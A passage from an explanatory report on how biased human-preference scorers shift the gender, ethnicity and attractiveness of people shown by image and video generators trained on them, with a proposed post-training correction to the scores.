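| Scorer trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% | – |

The last two rows give the best evidence that raters' preferences can reach a generator. Cai and colleagues built two training sets from the same pairs of pictures. Each pair showed a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. One set marked the man as preferred in every pair, and the other marked the woman. The resulting scorers moved the generated videos in opposite directions. Real raters are far less consistent, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

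A scorer's average gender preference doesn't fully predict how training on it changes the gender balance of generated images. HPSv2.1 has almost no average preference, yet training on it reduced the share of men from 90% to 61%, a slightly larger drop than with the scorer that Cai and colleagues had trained to prefer women. A preference for attractive faces may partly explain this. In Mannering and colleagues' test, HPSv2.1 and PickScore had the strongest such preference, and optimising for HPSv2.1 also made faces more female.

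Ethnicity followed a different pattern. HPSv2 gave white people the lowest average score of the seven groups, the reverse of what Abdel Magid and colleagues found for a scorer of the same family, yet the videos still showed mostly white people. Cai and colleagues report that HPSv2 and HPSv2.1 reduced white overrepresentation, but they seem to have compared each group's share with an equal split among only the groups that appeared. Four groups appeared before training and two after training on either scorer, so the equal share rose from a quarter to a half, which made the excess look smaller. If so, the actual share of white people hardly changed with HPSv2 and rose with HPSv2.1.

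Cai and colleagues suggest correcting the bias with a scorer that has the opposite bias. Their scorer that favors women made the videos more balanced, but not evenly across ethnic groups. Men still made up about 55% of the people in videos of East Asians and 69% in those of Middle Eastern people. A developer would also have to stop using such a scorer at the right point, because it still favors women when the generator is already balanced.

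### Correcting the score after training

Mannering and colleagues also tried to remove the attractiveness bias without retraining the scorer. They estimate the attractiveness A of each face and adjust the original score S:

$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

A program chooses the two constants by minimising

$$\|S - \hat S\|^2 + \lambda\, I(A; \hat S)$$

The first term keeps the new score close to the old one. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when neither helps predict the other. If β₀ is −0.5 and β₁ is 0, an image with a score of 8.0 and an attractiveness of 0.9 drops to 7.55, while one with a score of 7.8 and an attractiveness of 0.2 drops to 7.70, so the plainer face now ranks higher.

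They set the constants on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested them on 9,000 more. For HPSv3's scores of Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The largest remaining correlation for any pair of scorer and generator was 0.11.

The correction takes little compute, but it depends on a model that estimates attractiveness, and that model has its own biases. If a malformed face also looks unattractive, the correction would cancel part of a deserved penalty. It should not apply when the prompt mentions attractiveness.

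Mannering and colleagues did not train a generator on the corrected scores. A generator trained this way could produce attractive faces that the attractiveness model wrongly rates as plain, which would preserve the old bias. To test for this, a developer could train one generator on the original scores and another on the corrected ones, then have people judge how attractive the faces are and how well they match their prompts.
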